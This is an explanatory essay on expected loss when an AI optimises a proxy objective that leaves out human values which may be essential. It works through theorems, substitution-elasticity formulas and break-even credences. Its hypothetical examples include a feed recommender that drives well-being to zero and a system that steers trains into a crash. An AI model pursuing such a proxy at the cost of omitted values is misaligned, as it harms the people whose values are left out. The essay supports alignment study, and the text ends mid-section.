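# Expected loss when it is uncertain whether omitted human values are essential

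## What does it mean to leave a value out, and for that value to be essential?

An AI system that optimises needs an objective, a score that it acts to raise. The people who choose the objective usually care about more than the score measures, and a powerful system can do great damage to whatever is left out. How much this matters depends on whether other goods can make up for the damage, and often nobody knows. Designers then have to decide how much weight to give the possibility that nothing can replace the missing value, even if they think it unlikely. Work on this question draws on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), decision theory, and environmental economics, where economists have argued since the 1970s about whether manufactured goods can replace nature.

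### A recommender with two goals out of four

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates the problem with a system that chooses posts for a social media feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, they tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement. The paper models users' limited attention and the limited screen space by giving each of the four values a score and capping the sum of the squared scores at 100.

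Suppose the feed starts with scores of 2 for revenue, 3 for engagement, and 6 each for diversity and well-being. Any attention still going to diversity or well-being could instead raise revenue or engagement, so a thorough optimiser redirects all of it. The feed ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement, the two scores the optimiser was built to raise, and zero for diversity and well-being.

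The incomplete objective, here revenue plus engagement, is called the proxy objective. Diversity and well-being are omitted values because people care about them but the proxy objective does not include them. An omitted value's floor is the lowest level it can physically reach, which is zero in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a system that settles on the best state according to its proxy objective leaves every omitted value at its floor.

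*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why even competent designers leave things out by comparing objectives with contracts, which almost never cover every contingency. Nobody can think of all the circumstances that matter, spelling them out takes effort, and some things can't be measured or described. The paper concludes that misspecified objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. Incomplete objectives are also common outside AI, and *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) lists test scores standing in for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. A proxy can also include everything that matters but weight it badly, which is a separate problem from omission.

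Studies of real feeds support part of the recommender story. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown 806 users with the newest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger and more hostility to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 users of X, formerly Twitter. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the study found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

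Neither result puts well-being near its floor. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment with 9,386 people. Some kept the ordinary rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X, and the rest got one of five alternatives. The alternatives slightly reduced hostility between partisans and had no detectable effect on well-being. The recommender therefore illustrates how an omission works, but is weak evidence that one has been disastrous.

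### Scoring the outcome, and being unsure how to score it

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, judged by people's true values. In the recommender example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the four scores to get the feed's utility. The total falls from 17 to about 14, a modest loss because high revenue and engagement make up for most of the drop in the other scores. A different utility function might rate a feed that leaves its users with no well-being as worthless, however much it earns.

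Designers who cannot tell which rule is right can still assign each a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. To find the expected loss, they multiply the loss under each rule by their credence in that rule and add the results. Suppose they have a credence of 0.2 that an omission causes a loss of 50 units and 0.8 that it causes a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 units, of which 10 come from the rule they think is unlikely.

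People who are uncertain about what will happen can still score every possible outcome with a single utility function. If they are uncertain about their own values, they may know exactly what will happen but not which utility function should score it, so the expected loss adds together losses measured on different scales.

A utility function normally has no fixed zero or unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. Adding losses under two utility functions therefore requires a convention that puts them on a common scale. The simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes a scale on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, for both the humans and the AI system.

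### Substitutable or essential

*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) gives an example of two countries scored on two indicators. Country X scores 0.5 on both, while Country Y scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. An ordinary average gives each country 0.5, but the review holds that Y must score lower because an excellent result in one dimension cannot fully offset a zero in another. The review adds that the lower an indicator falls, the more the others must rise to compensate.

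That requirement leaves open how much lower Y should score. If Y gets 0.25, its strong indicator still raises its score, and a stronger one would raise it more. If Y gets 0, the strong indicator no longer counts, however strong it is. A value is substitutable if enough of other goods can make up for its complete loss, and essential if no amount can. The term "essential" comes from resource economics. FAO's *Natural resources and economic growth* takes the definition of an essential resource as one without which output is zero from Dasgupta and Heal (1974), and extends it to consumption.

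Economists have a standard formula that covers both cases. Let x be the amount of the omitted value and y the amount of other goods, neither of them below zero. Then

M = (½x^r + ½y^r)^(1/r)

is a measure of how good the combination is. The number r, which can be at most 1, controls how easily one good replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution expresses the same thing on a more familiar scale and equals 1/(1−r).

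At r = 1 the formula is the plain average of x and y, the elasticity is infinite, and a unit of one good is always worth a unit of the other. At r = 0 the exponent 1/r is undefined, but as r approaches 0 the formula approaches √(xy), with an elasticity of 1. At r = −1 it becomes 2xy/(x + y), with an elasticity of ½. As r approaches −∞, M approaches the smaller of the two amounts. *Ranking via Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium* (2009) lists this case as perfect complements, and left and right shoes are an example.

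With one unit of each good, M = 1. The table gives the amount of y that would bring M back to 1 as x shrinks.

| r | Elasticity | x falls to 0.8 | x falls to 0.01 | x falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 1.20 | 1.99 | 2 |
| ½ | 2 | 1.22 | 3.61 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 100 | no amount |
| −1 | ½ | 1.33 | no amount | no amount |

The last column shows that the omitted value is essential when the elasticity is 1 or less and substitutable when it is above 1. At exactly 1, other goods can still make up for any loss short of a total one, but the amount needed climbs steeply. Below 1, they cannot make up for some partial losses either. With r = −1, for example, M can never exceed 2x, so once x has dropped to 0.01, even unlimited wealth leaves M under 0.02. In the column for x = 0.8, all four results lie between 1.20 and 1.33, so the trade-offs people make over small losses are weak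 evidence of what a total loss would do.

Groth (2015), in lecture notes also titled *Natural resources and economic growth*, applies the formula to consumer goods and the services of nature. He reports that many environmental economists expect an elasticity below 1, because produced goods can hardly replace water, basic food or clean air. This view is specific to nature and does not automatically apply to content diversity or other values a designer might omit.

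The formula also simplifies by using a single elasticity at every level, which *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (2023) describes as a very common but very specific assumption. The paper also considers a variant in which replacement gets harder as supply falls towards a critical level above zero. Food is an obvious candidate, since people starve well before they have nothing at all to eat. For such a value, "none left" has to mean none above the critical level.

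### Bounded or unbounded below

Calling a value essential means that gains in other values cannot make up for losing it. It does not follow that the loss is infinitely bad. For example, someone who forgets the only passphrase to an encrypted archive cannot compensate with a faster computer or a larger disk, but the most they can lose is the archive. Likewise, in the formula with r = 0, reducing x from 1 to 0 reduces M from 1 to 0, so the loss is total but finite.

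A utility function is unbounded below if, for any number, some outcome has a utility lower than that number. The logarithm of M, for example, is 0 when M is 1, about −2.3 when M is 0.1 and about −6.9 when M is 0.001, and it falls without limit as M nears zero. Yet M and its logarithm rank all outcomes in the same order, and the omitted value is essential under both. Neth uses a different curve to make the general point that an order-preserving transformation can turn an unbounded utility function into a bounded one.

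The two imply different attitudes to risk. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of raising M from 1 to 1.1 and a 1% chance of reducing it to zero. Someone whose utility is M itself accepts, because the expected value is 1.089. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of M refuses, and would still refuse if the chance of zero were one in a trillion and the prize were a million times larger.

Utility can also be unbounded below when a value is substitutable. For example, if two bank accounts each have an unlimited overdraft, the balance of the first can fall below any figure, so total wealth has no lowest value. But a large enough deposit in the second can always make up the shortfall, so money in the first is substitutable.

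The floor matters here too, because an unbounded utility function yields an unlimited loss only if outcomes can physically get that bad. If utility is the logarithm of M, and physical limits stop x at 0.01 while y stays at 1, then M is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3.

Bounding utility does not by itself prevent severe loss. Cross and colleagues, who use a utility scale from 0 to 1, describe an AI system that controls two railway switches. Its values match the humans' exactly for three of the four possible settings and differ only for the fourth, in which the trains crash. Humans score the crash at 0 and the system scores it at 1, so the system steers towards it. Humans score the best setting at 0.9, so the loss is 0.9, which is finite but the largest possible in this example. Neth objects on similar grounds to the condition from which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive arbitrarily large losses. The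 condition excludes every utility function with a worst value, but surely a proxy objective can do serious harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument that a modest credence in the bad case can dominate the expected loss runs as follows.

1. A sufficiently capable system that pursues a proxy objective drives at least one omitted value to its floor, or close to it.
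2. If that value is essential, the resulting loss is much larger than anything the proxy objective gains if the value is substitutable.
3. People should have more than a negligible credence that the value is essential.
4. Losses and gains under the two hypotheses fit on a common scale, and people should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

These premises imply that the case where the omitted value is essential can account for most of the expected loss, even when people think that case is less likely. Running the system is worse in expectation than leaving the world alone if the credence that the value is essential exceeds the break-even credence, at which the two options are equally good in expectation. The larger the loss in premise 2 is relative to the possible gain, the lower the break-even credence.

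Premise 2 requires the loss to be large, but it does not require utility to be unbounded below. If utility is unbounded below and the outcome is bad enough, the loss can exceed any given gain, and the break-even credence can shrink towards zero. The argument is then open to the charge of fanaticism, which means letting a hypothesis with very low credence decide a choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. People who reject premise 4 need another rule for choosing, such as maximin, which ignores credences and picks the option with the best worst case.

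## How large is the loss in each case?

Premise 1 of the argument is about where an omitted value ends up, and premise 2 is about how bad its loss is. Neither involves credences, so we can examine both by working out the loss first when the omitted value is known to be substitutable, and then when it is known to be essential.

### A model of incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, like the recommender's four scores. Each attribute has a minimum value. A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and increasing any attribute uses more resources. People's utility function rises with every attribute.

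In the model, people cannot change the world themselves. They act through an AI system, to which they give a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The system starts from the present state and moves through possible states until the proxy objective gets arbitrarily close to its maximum, or rises without limit if it has none. The model assumes nothing else about the route, so the results hold whichever optimisation algorithm the system uses. They require the objective to stay fixed, but the same paper also considers people who revise it or switch the system off.

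### Why omitted values end at their floors

Theorem 1 is the earlier result that omitted values end at their floors. It holds for any continuous proxy objective that rises with every attribute it includes, as long as the system's path settles at some state.

The proof is by contradiction. If the system settled at a state where one omitted attribute was still above its floor, it could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy objective includes. The new state would be possible and would score higher on the proxy objective, so the system would not have reached the maximum, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

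In the recommender example, a feed might score 7 for revenue, 7 for engagement, 1 for diversity and 1 for well-being. The squares of these scores add up to the limit of 100, so one score can rise only if another falls. Cutting well-being to 0 frees one unit, which is enough to raise revenue from 7 to √50, or about 7.07. The sum of all four scores falls by 0.93, but the proxy objective rises by 0.07, so the system makes the trade. It can then cut diversity to 0 to raise engagement, after which both omitted scores are at 0 and no such trade remains.

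The proof works only if the system can lower one attribute and use the freed resources for another. If unhappy users clicked on fewer advertisements, cutting well-being might reduce revenue, and this step would fail. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth and extinction risk under advanced AI, includes a case where this obstacle is temporary. An AI system controls the economy and maximises only part of human consumption. The part it leaves out might be fresh water, oxygen or a survivable air temperature. If nobody yet has the technology to produce the maximised part without the omitted part, people survive until the system discovers it. The system then cuts the omitted part to its minimum, and people die once it falls below what they need to live.

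Theorem 1 also describes only where the system ends up in the long run, and Neth points out that any claim about speed would need further assumptions about how it gets there. Driving an attribute to its floor is also not necessarily bad. In Neth's example, two attributes share five units of resources, and people value the second twice as much as the first. A system that maximises the second alone drives the first to its floor, which is also what people would have chosen.

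A proxy objective can also lead to a floor if it includes every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates, as Cross and colleagues show. In one example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The system can buy cheap ingredients and serve more meals, or buy expensive ones and serve fewer. Some objectives of this kind reach their maximum where satisfaction has been sacrificed completely. For worlds where every attribute has upper and lower limits, their theorem implies that if people give a very bad rating to some efficient state (one where no attribute can rise without another falling), then some proxy of this kind leads there. This result is weaker than Theorem 1 in one respect, because it shows only that such a proxy exists, whereas Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that omits an attribute.

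### What "arbitrarily low" requires

Theorem 1 locates the omitted attributes without putting a price on their loss. Theorem 2 does that. For any number u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation u-costly if maximising the proxy objective eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, whatever the route. They prove that the following two conditions are equivalent:

1. For every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least u is compact.
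2. For every u, every proxy objective of the kind in Theorem 1 and every attribute it omits, there is some number B such that optimisation is u-costly if that attribute's floor is below B.

A set of states is compact if it contains its own boundary and does not extend infinitely in any direction. The first condition ignores the floors, as if attributes could fall without limit. It requires that changing the state far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or takes utility below u. Since this must hold for every u, utility must be unbounded below, which Neth criticises.

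To see why the first condition implies the second, consider all possible states whose true utility is at least some target u. This set is compact, so one state in it scores highest on the proxy objective. From that state, the system can make the same trade as before, lowering an omitted attribute and raising one that the proxy objective includes. The resulting state scores higher on the proxy objective than any state in the set, so the system must end up outside the set, where true utility is below u. The trade is possible only if the omitted attribute has room to fall, so the floor has to be low enough.

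Another of Neth's examples shows how much the floor matters. People care about happiness and beauty, and their utility is the sum of the two scores. Resources limit 2^happiness + 2^beauty to at most 20, so each extra point of happiness uses twice as many resources as the last. Both scores start at 2, for a total of 4, and the system maximises happiness alone. If beauty's floor is 0, happiness and the total both reach about 4.25. People end up slightly better off, even though the compactness condition holds.

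If beauty's floor is −10 instead, happiness rises only to about 4.32, and the total is about −5.7. Happiness can never exceed 4.33 in this world, however far beauty falls, so a floor of −1,000 would leave the total below −995. A low enough floor therefore takes total utility below any chosen number.

The floor is chosen after u, to be low enough for that u. In any one world the floors are fixed, so the loss has a limit. Utility rises with every attribute, so the worst possible state has every attribute at its floor, and in the model that state has a finite utility. Utility becomes "arbitrarily low" only across a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. Whether the real world resembles one with very low floors is a factual question about each omitted value. For instance, a feed's diversity can't fall below that of one post shown repeatedly.

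Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test that is sufficient for compactness. It applies when utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and when each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Compactness then holds if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Such diminishing returns are common, but the test does not show how low the floors are.

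### One outcome under five utility functions

We can compare the losses directly in a small example where people care about two goods, x and y, and start with one unit of each. An AI system raises total resources from 2 to 20 units, which can go to either good, but its proxy objective includes only x. It therefore drives y to its floor, one millionth of a unit, and x ends up at almost exactly 20. The omitted value here is y, whereas it was x when the formula for M was introduced, but M is the same either way because the formula treats the two goods alike.

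The table shows the change in utility under five functions. The good y is substitutable in the first two and essential in the other three, because those use M with an elasticity of 1, which is √(xy). With y at its floor, M is √(20 × 0.000001), or about 0.0045. The "even split" column shows what people would have gained if the system had provided ten units of each good.

| Utility function | Elasticity | Even split | y at 10^−6 | y at 10^−8 |
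|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y)/2 − 1 | infinite | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| M − 1 | 2 | +9 | +4 | +4 |
| M − 1 | 1 | +9 | −0.996 | −0.9996 |
| ln M | 1 | +2.3 | −5.4 | −7.7 |
| 1 − 1/M | 1 | +0.9 | −223 | −2,235 |

Each of the last two columns shows a single outcome scored with five different functions. If y is perfectly substitutable, losing it leaves people as well off as an even split would, because 20 units of x are as good as ten of each. With an elasticity of 2, people lose more than half of the possible gain but are still much better off than at the start. If y is essential, they end up worse off than at the start, by between about 1 and more than 2,000 units.

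The last three functions agree on the ranking of every outcome and differ only in their attitude to risk. They belong to a family that *The Economics of p(doom)* uses for consumption. With M in place of consumption, the formula is

u = (M^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where θ measures risk aversion. Setting θ to 0 gives M − 1, setting it to 2 gives 1 − 1/M, and ln M is the limit as θ approaches 1. The paper uses values of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, a range that it considers wide enough to cover reasonable estimates from studies of people's behaviour. At θ = 1.5 the loss in the example, with y at 10^−6, would be about 28.

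Those estimates are an unreliable guide here. The paper warns that people's attitudes to ordinary consumption may not show how much existential risk humanity should accept. It also applies the formula only where consumption is at least 1. In the example, M falls far below 1, where the choice of θ makes the most difference.

### The same answers near the starting point

All five functions equal zero at the starting point, since M is 1 when x and y are both 1. They also have the same slopes there. For any elasticity, the slope of M with respect to x is ½(M/x)^(1−r), which is ½ at the starting point. By symmetry, the slope with respect to y is also ½. Taking the logarithm divides these slopes by M, and using 1 − 1/M divides them by M², so neither changes the slopes when M is 1.

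Small changes therefore have almost the same effect under all five functions. If x rises by 0.02 and y falls by 0.01, every function gives a gain of 0.005 to three decimal places. But doubling x and halving y gives a gain of 0.25 under the first function, 0.125 under the second and exactly zero under the other three. No trade between outcomes that are certain can distinguish those three, but people's choices between gambles could.

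The damage can also come late. Suppose the system first brings total resources up to 20 and then gradually shifts them from y to x. When y is back at its original level of 1, x is 19 and M is about 4.4, so even people for whom y is essential are much better off than at the start. They remain better off until y falls to about 0.05, which is 95% below its original level. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the recommender, overall utility followed a similar pattern, rising at first, levelling off and then dropping quickly.

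The example gives the two goods equal importance, which affects the result. *Ranking via Arrow-Debreu Equilibrium* gives a more general form of √(xy) in which each good has its own exponent. If M were x^0.9 × y^0.1, y would still be essential, since M is zero whenever y is zero. But with x at 20 and y at one millionth, M would be about 3.7, so people would be better off than at the start. They would lose overall only if the floor were below about 2 × 10^−12. Unlike the five functions in the table, this one has different slopes at the start, so people's everyday choices could show that they give y less weight.

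A lower elasticity increases the loss. With an elasticity of ½ and equal weights, M is about two millionths when y is one millionth. The loss rises from 5.4 to about 13 under ln M, and from 223 to about 500,000 under 1 − 1/M.

### Limited losses and slow unlimited ones

As with the lost passphrase, the loss can be limited even when the omitted value is essential. Under M − 1 with an elasticity of 1, the loss cannot exceed 1, and lowering the floor from 10^−6 to 10^−8 adds only 0.004 to it. The loss is much smaller than the gain of 4 or 9 from the same outcome if y is substitutable.

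Even the loss of something people need to survive can be finite. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets utility to zero after extinction, so the loss is the welfare humanity would otherwise have had. That total can be finite if welfare counts for less the later it comes. The paper notes that without such discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value. The total loss could therefore be infinite because it continues forever, even if the loss in each year is finite.

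Theorem 2 applies to only two of the five functions, ln M and 1 − 1/M, both of which are unbounded below. The theorem needs attributes that can fall without limit, but amounts of a good cannot fall below zero, so the example fits the model only if the attributes are the logarithms of x and y. As the floor of y approaches zero, the floor of its logarithm falls without limit. Neth's happiness and beauty example is the ln M row in other units, with x as 2^happiness and y as 2^beauty. Beauty's floor of 0 corresponds to one unit of y, which is why people came to no harm.

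Losses with no upper limit can grow at different rates. Each time the floor becomes a hundred times lower, the loss under 1 − 1/M grows roughly tenfold, while the loss under ln M grows by 2.3. If y fell to 10^−80, roughly the ratio of one atom to all the atoms in the observable universe, the loss under ln M would be only about 91.

Premise 2 requires the loss if y is essential to be much larger than the gain if it is substitutable. If we assume that a unit of utility means the same under every function and compare each loss with the first function's gain of 9, only 1 − 1/M meets this requirement when the floor is one millionth. Under ln M, the loss exceeds 9 only when the floor is below about 8 × 10^−10.

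## What happens to the expected loss when we do not know which case holds?

Let p be the credence that the omitted value is essential. Let G be the gain from running the proxy objective if the value is substitutable, and D the loss if it is essential. Both are changes from the starting point, so leaving the world alone scores zero either way. Running the system changes expected utility by

(1 − p)G − pD.

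Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even credence:

p* = G/(G + D).

Leaving the world alone is better when p is above p*. For example, if the loss would be 99 times the gain, p* is 1%.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a medical rule of the same form, by Pauker and Kassirer, for treating a patient who may or may not be ill. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who is not. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%. Leaving the world alone corresponds to treating the patient. Leaving it alone avoids the loss D if the value is essential and forgoes the gain G if it is not, so B corresponds to D and H to G.

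Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule fails when doctors define a disease by the very outcome that treatment should prevent, because that outcome then counts in both the probability and the benefit. Designers could make a similar mistake by raising p because the loss would be terrible. The severity of the loss belongs in D and is not evidence that the value is essential, so raising p for that reason counts the severity twice.

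### Break-even credences in the example

In the example where an AI system drives y to its floor, the gain G is 9 if y is perfectly substitutable. The table combines this gain with the loss under each of the three functions that make y essential.

| Utility if y is essential | Loss, floor at 10^−6 | p* | Loss, floor at 10^−8 | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M − 1 | 0.996 | 90% | 0.9996 | 90% |
| ln M | 5.4 | 62% | 7.7 | 54% |
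| 1 − 1/M | 223 | 4% | 2,235 | 0.4% |

Suppose the floor is one millionth and designers have a credence of 10% that y is essential. Running the system changes expected utility by about +8.0 if the function for that case is M − 1, by +7.6 if it is ln M, and by −14 if it is 1 − 1/M. The expected loss from the case where y is essential exceeds the expected gain from the case where it is not only with the last function.

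A modest credence therefore dominates only if the loss grows steeply as y approaches zero, or if the floor is extremely low. p* falls to 10% only when the loss reaches 81, nine times the gain. Under 1 − 1/M, a floor of about seven millionths is enough. Under ln M, the floor would have to be about 2 × 10^−72. Under M − 1, no floor is low enough, because the loss never exceeds 1 and p* never drops below 90%.

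The stronger claim, that any credence at all is enough, holds only in the limit, because p* is above zero whenever the floor is. Under both ln M and 1 − 1/M, p* approaches zero as the floor does, but far more slowly under ln M.

A smaller gain also lowers p*. If the rival hypothesis is an elasticity of 2 instead of perfect substitutability, G is 4, and the break-even credences at a floor of one millionth are about 80%, 43% and 1.8%. A different common scale would change all these figures.

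### Where the world starts, and what else designers could do

Even when the loss is limited, p* can be low if there is little left to gain. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the world starts at s. The system takes the world to 1 if y is substitutable and to 0 if y is essential. Then G is 1 − s and D is s, so p* is 1 − s. In the M − 1 row, M starts at 1 and could reach 10, so s is 0.1 and p* is 90%. In a world that starts at 0.9, a credence of just over 10% that y is essential would be enough to justify stopping the system.

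In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a world where most outcomes are worth close to zero and the present state is worth much more. People's true reward lies between −1 and 1, so losses are limited. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the operator keeps the value of the grid as people run it now. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes will do catastrophically badly in expectation, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

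The actual world may not start so high. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the future could be, suggests treating the future's value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so each factor is essential. But it also argues that the world today falls far short of how good it could be, which implies a low s. A low s raises the break-even credence, even for people who are fairly sure that the factors multiply.

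Designers may also have a better alternative than leaving the world alone. Neth defines actual proxy loss as the utility lost relative to the status quo, and ideal proxy loss as the utility lost relative to the best possible state. The formula for p* uses actual proxy loss. In the example, no state is better than the even split, which is as good as the proxy objective's result if y is perfectly substitutable and far better if y is essential. So if the even split requires nothing extra, it has the higher expected utility whenever the credence that y is essential is above zero, even under M − 1.

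Including y would probably take some effort, since designers would have to find a way to measure it and put it in the objective. Neth's test is whether the disutility of this effort is less than the ideal proxy loss, or less than the expected ideal proxy loss when the loss is uncertain. If the disutility is one unit and the floor is one millionth, the even split is better once p exceeds about 10% under M − 1, 13% under ln M and 0.4% under 1 − 1/M. So, at least when the loss is limited, some effort to include y can be justified at a far smaller credence than not running the system at all.

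The formula also assumes that the system reaches the floor. If the system might fail to do anything, and this is equally likely whether or not y is essential, G and D shrink in proportion and p* stays the same, but p* rises if only the loss becomes less likely. Suppose the objective includes y but may give it the wrong weight, with a 10% chance of ending at the floor and a 90% chance of an even split. Perfect substitutability still gives a gain of 9 at either the floor or an even split. Under 1 − 1/M, the expected loss falls from 223 to about 21, and p* rises from 4% to about 30%.

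Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. Cross and colleagues prove that badly weighted objectives of this kind exist, but they note that their results do not show how likely training is to produce one. An estimate would need a probability for every objective that training might produce. They consider giving simpler objectives a higher probability, but an objective's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so the choice of language can make any particular objective's probability as high or as low as one likes.

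### Substitutability as a matter of degree

So far we have assumed that the omitted value is either essential or perfectly substitutable, but it may lie somewhere between the two, and people may not know where. In the late 17th century, the French administration planted oak forests to supply the navy with timber for ships two centuries later, but by then steel had replaced oak. Gollier (2019), in *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability*, asks how much a natural resource is worth today when nobody knows how replaceable it will be.

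His model uses the inverse of the elasticity of substitution, here called η. It is 0 for perfect substitutes, 1 when the elasticity is 1, and 2 when the elasticity is ½. It is also the income elasticity of the resource's value, so if consumption rises by 1% and the supply of the resource stays fixed, an extra unit becomes worth about η% more.

In Gollier's opening example, consumption grows tenfold over a century. If η is known to be 1, the value of the resource's services also grows tenfold. If η is equally likely to be 0 or 2, their value either stays the same or grows a hundredfold. The expected value is then 50.5 times today's, although the average η is still 1. The case where η is 2 accounts for about 99% of that expected value.

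The example leaves out uncertainty about growth, which works in the other direction. A resource with a high η is worth most if future people turn out to be rich, when they need an extra benefit least, and investors normally pay less for assets like that. Gollier proves that in his model this effect is always the weaker of the two, so greater uncertainty about η, with its average unchanged, always raises the value of the resource.

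Guéant, Guesnerie and Lasry (2012), in *Ecological Intuition versus Economic “Reason”*, found a similar effect with only two hypotheses, an elasticity of 0.8 and an elasticity of 1.2. Consumption grows while the environment stays the same, and people learn the true elasticity only when some permanent damage occurs. If p is the credence in the lower elasticity, the weight it receives in valuing the damage is

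pN/(pN + 1 − p),

where N is how many times more an extra unit of the environment is worth at that date if the elasticity is low. With p at 10%, the weight is 50% when N is 9 and 90% when N is 81. N grows exponentially with time, so the less likely hypothesis eventually takes nearly all the weight.

They consider damage that begins in 100 years and never ends, and ask how many times more the present generation should pay to prevent it than to spare itself one year of the same damage. With p at 10%, a rough calculation using the plain credences gives a minimum of just under 14 times. The adjusted weights raise the minimum to 31.5 times, and it would be 75 times if the lower elasticity were nearly certain. Neither elasticity is extreme, so the result does not depend on remote possibilities.

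### Normally distributed beliefs

An omitted value that shrinks while other goods stay fixed becomes scarce in the same way as a fixed resource in a growing economy. Let y, the amount of the omitted value, start at 1, and let the value of a small additional unit be y^−η, measured in other goods. This marginal value is then 1 at the start, whatever η is. Suppose beliefs about η follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s (not the starting point s used earlier).

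Write L for ln(1/y), which grows as y shrinks. Then y^−η equals e^(ηL). To find its expectation, multiply e^(ηL) by the normal density, which is proportional to exp(−(η − μ)²/2s²), and add up over all values of η. Completing the square in the exponent gives

ηL − (η − μ)²/2s² = μL + s²L²/2 − (η − μ − s²L)²/2s².

The last term describes another bell curve with the same width, centred on μ + s²L, so the area under it is the same as before. The other two terms do not depend on η and come out of the sum. The expected marginal value is therefore

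exp(μL + s²L²/2).

When y is 0.01, L is about 4.6. With μ = 1 and s = 0.5, the expected marginal value is about 1,417, compared with 100 if η were certainly 1. The table compares this with credence spread evenly over η from 0 to 2, with none outside that range.

| y | η certainly 1 | Normal, mean 1, s = 0.5 | Even spread, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,417 | 1,086 |
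| 0.001 | 1,000 | 389,000 | 72,000 |
| 10^−6 | 1,000,000 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^10 |

Uncertainty about η makes little difference while at least half of y remains, but it raises the expected marginal value more than tenfold under either set of beliefs once y is down to a hundredth. The two uncertain columns are still close at that point, and they differ by a factor of more than 600,000 by the time y is one millionth. The even spread can never give a higher figure than if η were certainly 2, but the bell curve does when y is below about 0.0003.

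The new centre of the bell curve, μ + s²L, shows which hypotheses account for the expected marginal value. When y is 0.01, the centre is at 2.15, so half of the expected marginal value comes from values of η above 2.15, to which the original beliefs gave a credence of about 1%. When y is one millionth, the centre is at about 4.5, and half of the expected marginal value comes from hypotheses with a combined credence of roughly one in 400 billion. As y shrinks, the expected marginal value depends on less substitutable cases with smaller credences.

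### An infinite value within a century

For any y above zero, the formula gives a finite number. Gollier gets an infinite value because he also treats economic growth as uncertain. Let b be the yearly variance of consumption growth relative to growth in the resource's services. For a given η, averaging over the possible growth paths for t years multiplies the expected value by a factor that rises with η roughly as exp(bη²t/2). If beliefs about η are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the credence in large values of η falls roughly as exp(−η²/2s²).

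As long as bt is less than 1/s², the credences fall faster than the values rise, and the average is finite. From the date t = 1/(bs²) onward, the credences no longer fall fast enough, and even a small additional service has infinite expected value. This resembles Weitzman's "dismal theorem" in climate economics, in which unlikely catastrophes make the expected loss infinite.

Gollier's calibration has a mean η of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each year there is a 1.7% chance of an economic catastrophe, in which consumption growth averages −30% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The critical date is then 1/(0.25² × 0.5²), or 64 years away. The discount rate for the resource's services, which measures how much less they are worth if they arrive later, is near 1.6% a year for services up to about four decades away. It is −8.7% for services 45 years away and −183% for those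 50 years away, where a negative rate means that later services are worth more. Without the catastrophes, growth would have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the critical date would be 2,500 years away by the same formula.

The infinite value comes entirely from the tails of the beliefs, where there is least evidence. A normal distribution assigns some probability to every number. In this calibration, about 2% goes to negative values of η, which do not correspond to any elasticity of substitution, and less than one part in three million goes to values above 3.5. Cutting off the distribution below zero and above 3.5 would barely change anyone's stated opinion, but it would make the value finite at every date. Gollier shows that if η is bounded above and below, the discount rate stays finite and eventually approaches the rate for one of the bounds.

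As y becomes scarce, the least substitutable hypothesis that people take seriously comes to dominate, whether or not their beliefs have long tails. But the value becomes infinite only if the tails extend forever and, in Gollier's model, growth is also uncertain.

### From the next unit to the whole loss

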